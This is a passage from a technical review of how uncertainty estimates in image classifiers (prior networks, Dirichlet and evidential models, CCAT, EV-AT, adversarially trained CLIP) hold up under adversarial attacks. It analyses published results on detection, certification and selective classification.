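Comparing the two attack objectives gives reason for suspicion. An image that matched the swapped Dirichlet perfectly would have fooled both the classifier and the detector, but the search for such images did worse than the search for images that matched only the class probabilities. Malinin and Gales blamed the difficulty of the optimisation. If they were right, the attack failed because the search was poor, and suitable images may well have existed. The attack that produced the 0.25 could have had the same problem to a lesser extent.

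Saturated outputs, a known cause of gradient masking, are less likely here. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on ballots, found that many outputs had saturated at exactly 0 and 1, which made the computed gradients zero. A prior network with β = 100 and ten classes has a target confidence of 92%, well short of saturation.

Passing every test on the list would not have ruled out gradient obfuscation. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that injects random noise into the network and shows none of the warning signs. The defence improved robustness against ordinary FGSM and PGD, but when the attacker averaged the gradient over several noise samples, the network was easier to attack than without the noise.

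Many researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to the diversity of its attacks, its fixed settings and its automatic convergence checks. AutoAttack would be useful for testing whether a prior network still predicts the correct class under attack, but its standard version is not designed to evade an uncertainty detector, so testing the detector would still require an adaptive attack.

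### Whether extra iterations count as robustness

The 2019 paper's main claim about security is that successful attacks on a prior network take more computation. The reviewer did not consider this a significant result, since masking gradients can have the same effect without making a network more robust. Malinin and Gales conceded that masking can make attacks take more computation, but still thought it significant to achieve this with an improved form of adversarial training that requires no extra computation during training. The reviewer replied that the field does not usually count extra attack iterations as progress, regardless of how much computation training takes.

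The reviewer has the better argument where security is the goal. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary, who will spend as long as it takes to find the best attack. An attack of 1,000 iterations also takes little computation compared with training. It requires 1,000 forward and backward passes on one small image, whereas training the CIFAR-10 network for 45 epochs on 50,000 images requires 2.25 million, even without counting the perturbed copies. An attacker with enough computation to train a comparable network could use it to attack more than 2,000 images instead.

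The result would mean more if the joint success rate had levelled off at 0.25. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations to see whether the success rate still rises, and Athalye and colleagues used up to 10,000 iterations when needed. *MemLoss* reports such a check, in which more iterations and more random restarts lowered its network's accuracy only slightly. Malinin and Gales do not report one, so 0.25 is best read as the success rate of one attack with a limited number of iterations, which a better attack could only raise.

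### Limits that the researchers acknowledged

Malinin and Gales write that their evaluation covers only L-infinity attacks, though in an appendix they also tried a version with an L2 bound, which limits the overall size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. They found the L2 version marginally more successful. They considered two other attacks especially important to test, the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack and an L1 attack called EAD, but adapting them to prior networks was not straightforward, and they left this to future work.

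In their reply to the reviewers, Malinin and Gales said they planned to repeat the attacks on a stronger architecture, study the effect of perturbation size, and try an attack that matches the swapped logits directly, which they expected to have better gradients. They could not finish these experiments in time for the reply because their old code did not work with the standard attack libraries. The area chair accepted the paper mainly for its argument about the direction of the KL divergence, but agreed with the reviewers that the experiments needed improvement. The published version still uses the original architecture and the bound of 30 levels, and refers readers to a new implementation for updated results.

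## Independent tests under attack

Kopetzki, Charpentier and three colleagues at the Technical University of Munich ran the first large independent test of whether these uncertainty estimates stay reliable under attack. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), they attacked four Dirichlet models, including a prior network. They published a revised version at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2021. Charpentier (2024) counts more than 138,800 attack settings in *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the study.

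The study tests whether high certainty still indicates a correct answer under attack, whether uncertainty can be used to detect images an attacker has altered, and whether OOD detection still works when perturbations target the uncertainty estimates.

### The models and the attacks

The other three models were the posterior network, the 2018 evidential method and a student distilled from an ensemble of five networks. For CIFAR-10, all four used VGG-16 with batch normalisation, and the scores are averages over five training runs. Only the prior network was trained on OOD images, which came from CIFAR-100. Its standard training included no perturbed images.

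The attacks used an L2 bound, so the square root of the summed squared pixel changes could not exceed a set radius. The radii ran from 0.1 to 4, for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.1 allows each value to change by about half a pixel level, and a radius of 4 allows about 18 levels. The 2019 bound of 30 levels per value allows an L2 change of up to 6.5.

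A label attack runs PGD on the cross-entropy loss to change the predicted class. An uncertainty attack runs PGD on the differential entropy.

The main results are AUC-PR scores for rankings by differential entropy. To interpret them, one needs the chance value, which is the share of positives, and also the lowest possible value, which is well above zero in some of these tests. With P positives and N negatives, the worst ranking puts every negative first. By the time a detector reaches the k-th positive, it has flagged N + k inputs, so its precision is k/(N + k). Averaging over all the positives gives approximately

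lowest AUC-PR = 1 − (N/P) ln(1 + P/N)

With equal numbers of positives and negatives, this is 1 − ln 2, or 30.7%.

### Certainty as a sign of a correct answer

For the first question, Kopetzki and colleagues ran label attacks on the test images and checked whether correct answers had lower differential entropy than wrong ones. Their text describes the wrong answers as the positives, but the scores make sense only if the correct answers are. At radius 4, about 95% of the prior network's answers were wrong, and no ranking of such a large group of positives could score as low as the reported 3.0. The chance value is therefore the accuracy under attack. The prior network's results on CIFAR-10 were as follows, with the last column calculated from the accuracy:

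| Radius | AUC-PR | Chance (accuracy) | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9 | 88.2 | 71.4 |
| 0.1 | 77.7 | 77.8 | 57.1 |
| 0.2 | 60.5 | 68.4 | 46.8 |
| 0.5 | 37.6 | 54.0 | 33.9 |
| 1 | 24.9 | 37.9 | 21.9 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 2.6 |

Most of the fall from 92.9 to 3.0 comes from the loss of accuracy, which left fewer correct answers to rank. The ranking also went from slightly useful on unaltered images to useless at radius 0.1 and misleading from 0.2 onwards, where the network tended to be more certain of its wrong answers than of its correct ones. The attack probably causes this directly, because PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. This pushes the image deep into the region of a wrong class, while images that keep their label end up close to a boundary.

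The prior network stayed more accurate under attack than the other models, with 37.9% accuracy at radius 1, where none of the others exceeded 2.7%. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that training on OOD images works as a kind of robust training. The advantage had mostly disappeared by radius 4, where PGD reduced the prior network's accuracy to 5.1%. The one-step FGSM attack reduced it only to 46.8% at the same radius.

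### Detecting altered images

The second test mixed original images with equal numbers of perturbed ones, so random guessing would score 50, and the lowest possible score is 30.7. With differential entropy as the uncertainty measure, the prior network scored 53.3 at radius 0.1, peaked at 56.0 at 0.2 and fell to 35.4 at 4. With the largest perturbations, it was usually more certain about the altered image than about the original. Malinin and Gales saw the same effect in 2018 when they attacked their ordinary prior network without trying to evade its detector. In one of Kopetzki and colleagues' examples, the predicted class changed from frog to deer or bird while the precision stayed about the same or rose.

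The FGSM attack was easier to detect, with scores between 58.4 and 70.1. This fits the better results Malinin and Gales obtained against one-step attacks.

These scores include every perturbed image, even those the network still classifies correctly, whereas the joint success rate counts only attacks that change the prediction. The score of 53.3 at radius 0.1 is therefore not very informative, because most of those images kept their predicted labels and hardly differed from the originals. The score at radius 4 is more informative because nearly all the predictions were wrong at that radius.

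Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that none of the models can detect PGD label attacks with any measure of uncertainty, but their tables contain exceptions. On MNIST, the prior network's detection score was 97.1 at radius 0.5 and 82.9 at radius 4, where its accuracy was 4.8%. On CIFAR-10, the posterior network's detection score at radius 4 was 80.7 using mutual information. However, these attacks were not designed to evade the detector, and an adaptive attacker might have done so.

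### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

An attacker may want to change a model's uncertainty estimate without changing the predicted label. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) distinguishes two aims. Raising the uncertainty can make a system unusable, because the system then rejects inputs it could have handled. Lowering it can make the system accept an input that a person should have examined.

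Dirichlet models make such attacks easy to set up, because the differential entropy has an exact formula and PGD can follow its gradient. Kopetzki and colleagues either raised it for CIFAR-10 images or lowered it for SVHN images, and left the other set unaltered. The table gives the AUC-PR for telling the two sets apart when the attack was on the CIFAR-10 images:

| Model | Radius 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
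|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network | 54.4 | 40.1 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Posterior network | 81.8 | 64.3 | 22.4 | 17.6 | 16.4 |
| Distilled student | 82.8 | 71.4 | 28.9 | 16.0 | 15.4 |
| Evidential deep learning | 80.3 | 62.4 | 21.7 | 17.9 | 15.6 |

The paper again describes the OOD images as the positives, and again the numbers contradict this. The test sets contain 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 26,032 SVHN images. If the SVHN images were the positives, the lowest possible score would be 50.8. With the CIFAR-10 images as positives, it is

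1 − 2.6032 × ln(1.3841) ≈ 0.154

The prior network's score of 15.4 is therefore the worst possible, while chance is 27.8. The attack almost completely reversed the ranking, so familiar images appeared more uncertain than SVHN house numbers. The AUROC, which does not depend on the share of positives, fell from 62.4 to 0.3. Attacking the SVHN images had nearly the same effect, with an AUC-PR of 15.4 and an AUROC of 1.6 at radius 4.

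A strong enough perturbation should be able to reverse the ranking from any score that depends on the pixels, so the size of the perturbation matters more than the reversal itself. The prior network's AUROC was already below 50 at radius 0.1, an average change of half a pixel level. The other three models fell below 50 between radius 0.2 and 0.5, or roughly one to two levels.

The prior network was more robust on MNIST. Its AUC-PR for telling digits from handwritten Japanese characters fell from 99.6 to 93.8 at radius 1, and came close to the minimum of 30.7 only at radius 4, where it was 32.0.

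The prior network's early failure on CIFAR-10 partly reflects its poor detection of OOD images before any attack. Its AUROC on unaltered images was 62.4, whereas Malinin and Gales had reported 98.2 for the same three image sets, using mutual information. Batch normalisation may be one cause, since Shen and colleagues found that removing it improved detection by prior networks. The training target may be another. Kopetzki and colleagues give its usual value as 10 for the correct class and 1 for the others, which makes the precision 19 for familiar images and 10 for OOD images, compared with 110 and 10 in 2019. With the smaller target, mutual information is 0.20 for a clear familiar image and 0.37 for an OOD image, so small errors by the network can more easily reverse their order.

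The choice of OOD training images also matters, as in the earlier experiments. In another CIFAR-10 comparison, Charpentier's thesis tested a reverse-KL prior network trained with SVHN as its OOD images. Using precision as the uncertainty measure, the network detected SVHN with an AUC-PR of 99.9 but celebrity face photographs with only 59.6.

A higher starting score would probably not have made the prior network robust to larger perturbations. The other three models all started above 80 and had fallen close to the minimum by radius 1.

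### What adversarial training changed

In the preprint, Kopetzki and colleagues also trained the models on images perturbed by label attacks, by uncertainty attacks, and by random noise. The table compares the prior network's standard training with training on label attacks. The last row gives the AUC-PR for the uncertainty attack on the CIFAR-10 images.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Radius 0.1, standard | Radius 0.1, adversarial | Radius 1, standard | Radius 1, adversarial | Radius 4, standard | Radius 4, adversarial |
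|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.8 | 69.6 | 37.9 | 46.4 | 5.1 | 11.1 |
| Detecting label attacks | 53.3 | 54.4 | 49.2 | 51.1 | 35.4 | 40.6 |
| Detecting SVHN | 40.1 | 17.0 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 15.4 | 16.1 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under the larger attacks but lowered it under the smallest. It barely helped the network detect altered images, and it made OOD detection much worse. The OOD detection score under the smallest attack was 17.0, close to the minimum of 15.4. Such a small perturbation is unlikely to have caused the whole drop, so the network probably ranked many house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images even without an attack. Training on uncertainty attacks gave almost the same score, 17.3.

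The training target may be one reason. Charpentier explains that the perturbed images kept the labels of the originals. If they also kept the sharp target, the network learned to be confident about images that differ from natural ones, and some of that confidence may have extended to images of house numbers.

The effect on MNIST was mixed. At radius 4, training on label attacks raised the prior network's accuracy from 4.8% to 79.5%. OOD detection improved from 32.0 to 62.6 when the attack was on the digits, but fell from 73.9 to 37.3 when it was on the Japanese characters.

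### Certified detection

The preprint also includes certificates that use randomised smoothing and do not depend on any particular attack. Kopetzki and colleagues describe them as the first for Dirichlet models. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) describes randomised smoothing as a probabilistic guarantee that the smoothed classifier's prediction will not change within an L2 ball around an input.

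Smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the model on each copy and takes the majority answer. Moving the original input slightly shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the new cloud still overlaps heavily with the old one, so a large majority can't disappear at once. For a yes-or-no decision, if a share p of all possible noisy copies gives the majority answer, no perturbation smaller than

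R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. In practice p has to be estimated from a finite sample, which is why the guarantee holds only with high probability.

To turn OOD detection into a yes-or-no decision, Kopetzki and colleagues set a threshold on the differential entropy, chosen to give the highest accuracy on validation data. The table gives the percentages of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images that the smoothed prior network placed on the correct side of the threshold with a certificate:

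| Training | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.1 | SVHN, σ = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.2 | SVHN, σ = 0.2 | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | SVHN, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.2 | 3.7 | 97.8 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Random noise | 1.5 | 97.5 | 0.8 | 99.4 | 89.3 | 38.7 |
| Label attacks | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 31.1 | 60.7 |
| Uncertainty attacks | 1.1 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that each model is robust on either familiar or OOD data, and that achieving both is difficult. Many of the prior network's results have a simpler explanation, which is that it gives nearly every input the same label. A detector that labels every input familiar is perfectly robust, because no perturbation can change its output. It scores 100% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on SVHN, exactly as the prior network did with standard training and σ = 0.5. Several other entries are close to these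 scores or to those of a detector that labels every input OOD.

The noise may have caused this. At σ = 0.5, its standard deviation is half the range of pixel values, and the smoothed prior network could certify the correct class for only 11.8% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. If noise this strong raises or lowers the differential entropy of every image, familiar and OOD images end up on the same side of the threshold.

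A certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, so a certified prediction can still be wrong. After training on label attacks, with σ = 0.2, the prior network wrongly classified every CIFAR-10 image as OOD, and every one of these predictions was certified. Kopetzki and colleagues consider such certified errors worse than adversarial examples.

The trade-off was weaker where the detector already worked well. On MNIST with σ = 0.1, the standard prior network had correct certificates for 97.0% of digits and 98.7% of Japanese characters. On CIFAR-10 with the same σ, a posterior network trained with random noise reached 63.3% on familiar images and 93.4% on SVHN. The two goals can therefore be compatible in principle, at least for small perturbations.

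### Median smoothing in the published version

In the version published at ICML, Kopetzki and colleagues (2021) report that adversarial training had only a minor effect but that a new method, median smoothing, "significantly increases robustness". According to Charpentier's thesis, the method needs no threshold. It computes the differential entropy of many noisy copies of each input and uses the median as the score.

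If an attacker moves the input by at most r, the new median is guaranteed to lie between the quantiles Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) of the original scores. When r equals σ, these are roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles. To find the worst possible AUC-PR, the researchers give every familiar image its highest possible score and every OOD image its lowest.

For the prior network on CIFAR-10, the improvement from smoothing is smaller than it looks from the scores, because the smoothed tests of OOD detection used equal numbers of familiar and OOD images. This raises the chance score from 27.8 to 50 and the minimum possible score from 15.4 to 30.7. Under an uncertainty attack of radius 0.1 on familiar images, the score was 40.1 without smoothing, which is above chance, and 43.3 with it, which is below chance. At radius 2, the score rose from 15.4 to 45.4, so a completely reversed ranking became a nearly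 random one.

The other two tests show a similar change. The smoothed prior network scored between 50.0 and 50.6 at detecting label attacks at radii from 0.1 to 2, which is no better than guessing. When its certainty was used to predict whether its answers were correct, it scored 59.9 at radius 0.5, up from 37.6 before smoothing. Chance would be 54.0 if smoothing left accuracy unchanged. On unaltered images, the score fell from 92.9 to 86.8.

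The guarantees were also weak. The guaranteed minimum for the prior network's OOD detection score was 33.5 at radius 0.1 and 30.7 from radius 1 upward, and every detector reaches 30.7 automatically. Charpentier's later assessment of the study, in the thesis, is more cautious than the ICML abstract. Charpentier writes that smoothing and adversarial training "have shown only small improvement" and that robust uncertainty estimation remains unsolved.

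### How far the results apply to the reverse KL

The study is good evidence that a prior network with standard training does not resist attacks on CIFAR-10. But the 2019 adversarial training gives perturbed images a wide target that still favours the correct class. None of the training methods in the study used such a target, so their failure does not show that the 2019 method would also fail.

It is also uncertain which loss the prior network used. The preprint describes it as the reverse KL, but the formula in its appendix, like the one in the thesis, puts the target first and the model second, which is the forward KL. This may be only a misprint, and the scores are mixed evidence. Mutual information was worse than differential entropy at detecting unaltered SVHN images (AUROC 48.0 against 62.4), as one would expect from the forward KL. But the forward KL should also give ambiguous images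 high mutual information, making mutual information useful for detecting mistakes. Yet on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, ranking answers by mutual information gave an AUC-PR of 82.7, below the chance value of 88.2.

If the network did use the forward KL, the study tested the 2018 loss and provides less evidence about the reverse KL. The results for the other models would not be affected, and those models failed in much the same way with different losses.

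### Later tests of other uncertainty methods

Other researchers have since found similar weaknesses in models without a Dirichlet output, so the problem is not specific to prior networks or to the direction of the KL divergence. Rudner, Tsilivis and Kempe (2024) examined the claim that Bayesian neural networks are inherently robust. On three similar tasks (predicting labels, detecting attacks and detecting inputs with unfamiliar content), they found the networks highly susceptible to even fairly simple attacks. Ledda (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, also studies attacks that target the uncertainty estimate.

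Studies differ on how much adversarial training helps uncertainty estimates. Kopetzki and colleagues found that it did little, whereas *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* reports that defending against ordinary adversarial examples also makes the estimates more secure under common attacks, without a separate defence. Its evidence is a theoretical argument and tests of several models in RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially robust classifiers.

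The two results may be compatible. The RobustBench models were built to resist label attacks, but the adversarially trained prior network still had only 11.1% accuracy at radius 4, so its training may have been too weak. Robust class probabilities also do not guarantee a robust precision. Testing this would require a prior network with strong adversarial training and an attack on its precision.

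## Flagging attacked inputs or keeping predictions stable

The 2019 training procedure teaches the network to output a wide distribution for perturbed images, so that a detector can reject them. Most other defences try to keep the network's answer and confidence the same before and after the perturbation. Flagging lets a system fail safely when it can't find the right answer, while stable predictions let it keep working under attack. No network can fully achieve both for the same image, because flagging requires the perturbation to change the output.

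### The case for each aim

The main argument for flagging is that correct answers under attack are hard to get. *ATRO* (2020) points out that it is difficult to make a flexible model robust against every adversarial input, and proposes letting a two-class classifier abstain for a fixed penalty between 0 and 1/2. The classifier could reject everything if the penalty were 0, and guessing would always be better than abstaining if it were above 1/2. Many studies do not penalize rejecting perturbed inputs. *GAT* (2019), for example, counts any rejected perturbed input as properly handled, even if the classifier would have been right.

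The argument for stability is that a small perturbation rarely changes the right answer. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that encounters a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign. If the car rejects the image, a person may have to intervene, so an attacker who only wants to disrupt the car can do so without making it misread the sign.

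Flagging attacked inputs and keeping predictions stable conflict most clearly when the perturbation is tiny and the classifier could still have answered correctly. A large perturbation, by contrast, may turn an image into one that belongs to another class, and a stable prediction would then be wrong.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) illustrate this in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* with two points on a line that are ε apart and have different labels. The first point has 60% of the data and the second has 40%. Ordinary adversarial training with a bound of ε pushes the network to predict each point's label at both points. The network then does best by predicting the more common class everywhere, which gives an error of 40%. If the target is less confident for perturbed inputs, the network can classify both points correctly.

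### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Stutz and colleagues' method, CCAT, flags attacked inputs using ordinary softmax outputs. For a perturbation δ, the target is a mixture of the correct label and equal class probabilities:

target = λ(δ) × correct label + (1 − λ(δ)) × (1/K, …, 1/K)

λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖/ε))^ρ

Here ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel, ε is the training bound and ρ is 10. With ten classes, the target confidence in the right class is 100% for an unaltered image, 41% at a tenth of the bound and 10% at the full bound. The hope is that the network will also have low confidence on images with larger perturbations and on kinds of attack not used in training.

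Each training batch is half unaltered and half perturbed. The attack runs 40 steps of PGD to maximise confidence in any wrong class, so the network trains against attacks designed to avoid rejection. The 2019 prior networks trained only against a single FGSM step, and their target for perturbed images did not depend on the perturbation's size.

For testing, Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that the system accepts 99% of the unaltered images it classifies correctly. The robust error is the percentage of mistakes among the test images for which an attacker can find a version the system accepts. The table compares CCAT with adversarial training on the same mixture of images, using the same rejection rule. The bounds are for pixel values from 0 to 1.

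| Data set and attack | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, training bound of 0.3 | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| MNIST, bound of 0.4 | 100.0 | 11.9 |
| SVHN, training bound of 0.03 | 56.0 | 39.1 |
| SVHN, bound of 0.06 | 88.4 | 53.1 |
| CIFAR-10, training bound of 0.03 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| CIFAR-10, bound of 0.06 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 bound of 2 | 98.4 | 52.2 |

CCAT did much better than adversarial training against most attacks it had not trained on, but on CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse against the attack it had trained on. It also lost less accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Before any rejection, its error was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for a plain network.

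These figures combine seven attacks with many random restarts and take the worst result for each image. On SVHN, the best single run against CCAT produced an error of 23.6%, far below the combined 39.1%. For adversarial training, the best single run produced 52.1%, and the combined error was 56.0%. A test that uses one attack, as the main 2019 test of prior networks did, can therefore make a network trained to flag attacks look much safer than it is.

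### The cost of rejecting small perturbations

Chen and colleagues tested CCAT on MNIST with a bound of 0.4. It rejected only 1.82% of unaltered digits, and its robust accuracy was 75.5% when rejecting a perturbed digit did not count as an error. But for 99.3% of the digits, it rejected at least one perturbation no larger than 0.02. This is probably because the training target lowers confidence quickly as perturbations grow. With the bound of 0.3 that Stutz and colleagues used for MNIST, the target confidence is already down to 55% at a perturbation of 0.02.

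To measure both aims, Chen and colleagues divide perturbations by size at a fraction α of the full bound ε. A wrong answer that the system accepts always counts as an error, but a rejection counts only if the perturbation is no larger than αε. At α = 0, rejecting a perturbed input is never an error. At α = 1, every rejection is an error, and the measure is the ordinary robust error. Plotting the error for all values of α shows how much a defence depends on rejecting small perturbations. If the loss for a rejection falls linearly from 1 for an unaltered input to 0 at the full bound, the expected total loss is the area under this curve.

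They also prove when rejection can help. Their result applies to any two-class classifier that is modified to reject every input within a distance δε of its decision boundary. An attacker then has to cross the boundary and the rejection band beyond it to get a wrong answer accepted. With a perturbation of size ε, this is possible only if the original input is within (1 − δ)ε of the boundary. But a perturbation of size αε can cause a rejection if the input is within (α + δ)ε of the boundary.

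Suppose the bound is 8 pixel levels and the rejection band is 4 levels wide on each side. If rejecting a perturbed input never counts as an error, the original classifier needs to be robust only to 4 levels. If rejections count as errors only for perturbations of up to 4 levels, it has to be robust to 8, so the band brings no guaranteed benefit. If rejections always count as errors, it has to be robust to 12, and rejection may make things worse. Chen and colleagues show that no method can improve on this trade-off in the worst case. Their defence, based on this analysis, reduced the total loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods.

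### Evidential adversarial training

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, try to combine the two aims. They want the system to stay confident when a perturbation leaves the prediction correct and to be uncertain when it causes a mistake. Their method, EV-AT, computes its concentration parameters α_c from evidence in the same way as the 2018 evidential method.

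The loss on unaltered images has two parts. The paper defines the first as the negative logarithm of the label's mean probability, which is ordinary cross-entropy, but its list of training settings gives the expected loss, ψ(α_0) − ψ(α_y) for label y, which also depends on the precision. The second part resets the right class's parameter in the output to 1 and penalises the KL divergence from the resulting Dirichlet to the flat Dirichlet. This discourages evidence for wrong classes without limiting evidence for the right one.

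For perturbed images, EV-AT works with the logarithms of the concentration parameters, η_c = ln α_c. PGD starts from a random point within the bound and searches for the perturbation that changes η the most. Training then minimises

loss on the unaltered image + β × D(η, η_adv)

where η_adv is the output for the perturbed image and β is a weight, not a target precision as in the 2019 loss. D is a modified KL divergence called IKL. This alignment term doesn't use the label, so the only lesson from the perturbed image is that its output should match the unaltered one.

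A lemma explains the choice of logarithms. If no η_c changes by more than ρ, each concentration parameter changes by a factor between e^(−ρ) and e^ρ, and so does their sum, the precision. Each mean probability is a parameter divided by the precision, so it changes by a factor between e^(−2ρ) and e^(2ρ). With ρ = 0.1, the precision changes by at most about 10% and each mean probability by at most about 22%. The predicted class can't change if its parameter is more than 1.22 times the next largest.

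The lemma describes what follows from a small drift but does not guarantee one. Training lowers the average drift that PGD finds on the training images, but a new image or a stronger attack may produce a larger drift.

### The selective-classification benchmark

Sournac and colleagues compared EV-AT with six other forms of adversarial training as selective classifiers, which may abstain on inputs they are uncertain about. They tested a large network (WideResNet-34-10) and a smaller one (PreActResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with four kinds of data augmentation and three random seeds. The main attack was AutoAttack with a bound of 8 pixel levels. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a search for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and a random search that needs no gradients.

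The main score, AUGRC, is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs the system accepts, and generalised risk is the share of all inputs that it both accepts and misclassifies. AUGRC averages this risk over every level of coverage, so lower is better. For an error rate e and an AUROC of A for ranking mistakes as more uncertain than correct answers, it equals

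AUGRC = e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − A)

The first term remains even with a perfect ranking, and the second is the amount added by ranking errors badly. The table gives results in percent for the large network on CIFAR-10 with basic augmentation.

| Training method | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, AutoAttack | AUROC for mistakes, AutoAttack | AUGRC, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1 | 51.6 | 97.5 | 12.3 |
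| Adversarial training with AWP | 85.3 | 53.6 | 96.6 | 11.6 |
| TRADES | 84.5 | 52.9 | 93.0 | 12.8 |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.9 | 55.9 | 93.9 | 11.3 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0 | 56.2 | 93.2 | 11.3 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 85.0 | 50.4 | 93.2 | 14.0 |
| EV-AT | 88.2 | 55.4 | 97.0 | 10.7 |

AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) also perturbs the network's weights during training. TRADES and IKL-AT penalize differences between the network's outputs for unaltered and perturbed images, which directly encourages stable predictions.

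Several defences improved robust accuracy but made the ranking of mistakes worse. IKL-AT was the most accurate under attack, and with a perfect ranking its AUGRC would have been 9.6, the lowest in the table. Its poor ranking added 1.7 points, compared with 0.7 for EV-AT. Averaged over all four augmentations and over unaltered and attacked images, IKL-AT had higher accuracy than ordinary adversarial training (69.9% versus 68.1%) but a worse AUGRC (8.00 versus 7.85). EV-AT had the best averages, with 71.8% accuracy and an AUGRC of 6.52.

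How well a model ranks its mistakes affects how many images it can accept at a given risk. With AugMix augmentation and a permitted risk of 5%, TRADES with AWP could accept only 26% of attacked images, and IKL-AT 23%.

EV-AT's lead was less consistent in other settings. On CIFAR-100 with the large network and basic augmentation, IKL-AT beat EV-AT on both average accuracy (47.9% against 46.9%) and AUGRC (17.5 against 18.0, where lower is better). With the smaller network on CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training had a slightly lower AUGRC than EV-AT for two of the four augmentations.

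The high AUROCs under AutoAttack probably overstate how well uncertainty identifies mistakes. AutoAttack's standard code returns the original image if none of its attacks changes the prediction, so the test compares perturbed images that the network got wrong with unaltered images that it got right. PGD perturbs both groups. With Cutout augmentation, ordinary adversarial training had an AUGRC of 12.2 under AutoAttack but 15.5 under 100 steps of PGD, although PGD is the weaker attack.

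The PGD scores come from a supplementary test in which every method used the entropy of the mean to decide what to reject. EV-AT still had the best averages over unaltered and attacked images, but its lead on the attacked images was small. With Cutout, its AUGRC under PGD was 13.1, compared with 13.4 for TRADES with AWP. With AugMix, the scores were 13.2 and 13.3. EV-AT's accuracy under this attack was about 60%, so an AUGRC of 13.1 implies an AUROC of roughly 79% for separating its mistakes from its correct predictions.

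None of these attacks was designed to keep uncertainty low. EV-AT's training attack targets the Dirichlet, but it is optimized for any large change, not specifically for a confident mistake. The benchmark therefore lacks the kind of adaptive test that Stutz and colleagues used for CCAT.

### Aligned outputs and higher entropy

Sournac and colleagues illustrate their method with a drawing in which EV-AT pushes perturbed inputs towards higher entropy, where the system rejects them. But no term in the loss does this. The alignment term is lowest when the outputs for the unaltered and perturbed images are identical, which makes their entropies identical too.

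The paper also includes a stability lemma, which limits how much the entropy can change when the mean prediction changes slightly. With ten classes, where the maximum entropy is 2.30, moving 5% of the probability between classes can change the entropy by at most 0.31. If an image's entropy is further than this from the rejection threshold, a perturbation with that effect can't change whether the system accepts or rejects the image. An accepted image stays accepted, which is useful if the prediction is still correct but doesn't help to flag an attack.

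Alignment could still improve the ranking of mistakes in another way. If an image lies close to a decision boundary, the network may be unable to give the same confident, correct output for every perturbation of it. As a compromise, training may also reduce the network's confidence in the unaltered image. Images that are easy to attack would then have high entropy even before an attack, and the system could reject them without detecting the attack itself. The benchmark's accuracy and AUGRC scores are compatible with this explanation, but testing it would require the entropy of each image before and after an attack, which those scores do not include.

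Sournac and colleagues changed one component at a time, using AugMix on CIFAR-10, and their results suggest that the loss on unaltered images matters more for the ranking than the drift-maximising attack. Replacing the evidential loss with cross-entropy lowered the AUROC under AutoAttack from 95.9 to 93.1, about the level of TRADES and IKL-AT. Replacing the drift-maximising attack with ordinary label attacks slightly improved the average AUGRC, from 6.67 to 6.38, and lowered accuracy by only 0.25 points.

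Removing the alignment term reduced accuracy to 1% under AutoAttack and to 39% on unaltered images. A network trained without a defence normally exceeds 90% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so something else probably went wrong in that run, and the run is poor evidence for how much the alignment term contributes.

### Calibrating an adversarially trained CLIP model

*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) applies a Dirichlet distribution to CLIP. CLIP converts an image and a written label, such as "This is a photo of a dog", into vectors and measures their similarity. This lets it classify images into categories it wasn't specifically trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. Lu and colleagues found that attacks on CLIP usually lowered both its accuracy and its entropy, so it made more mistakes and was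 more confident in its predictions.

Their method, UCAT, turns the similarity s_k between an image and label k into a concentration parameter:

α_k = exp((s_k + 1) / 0.07)

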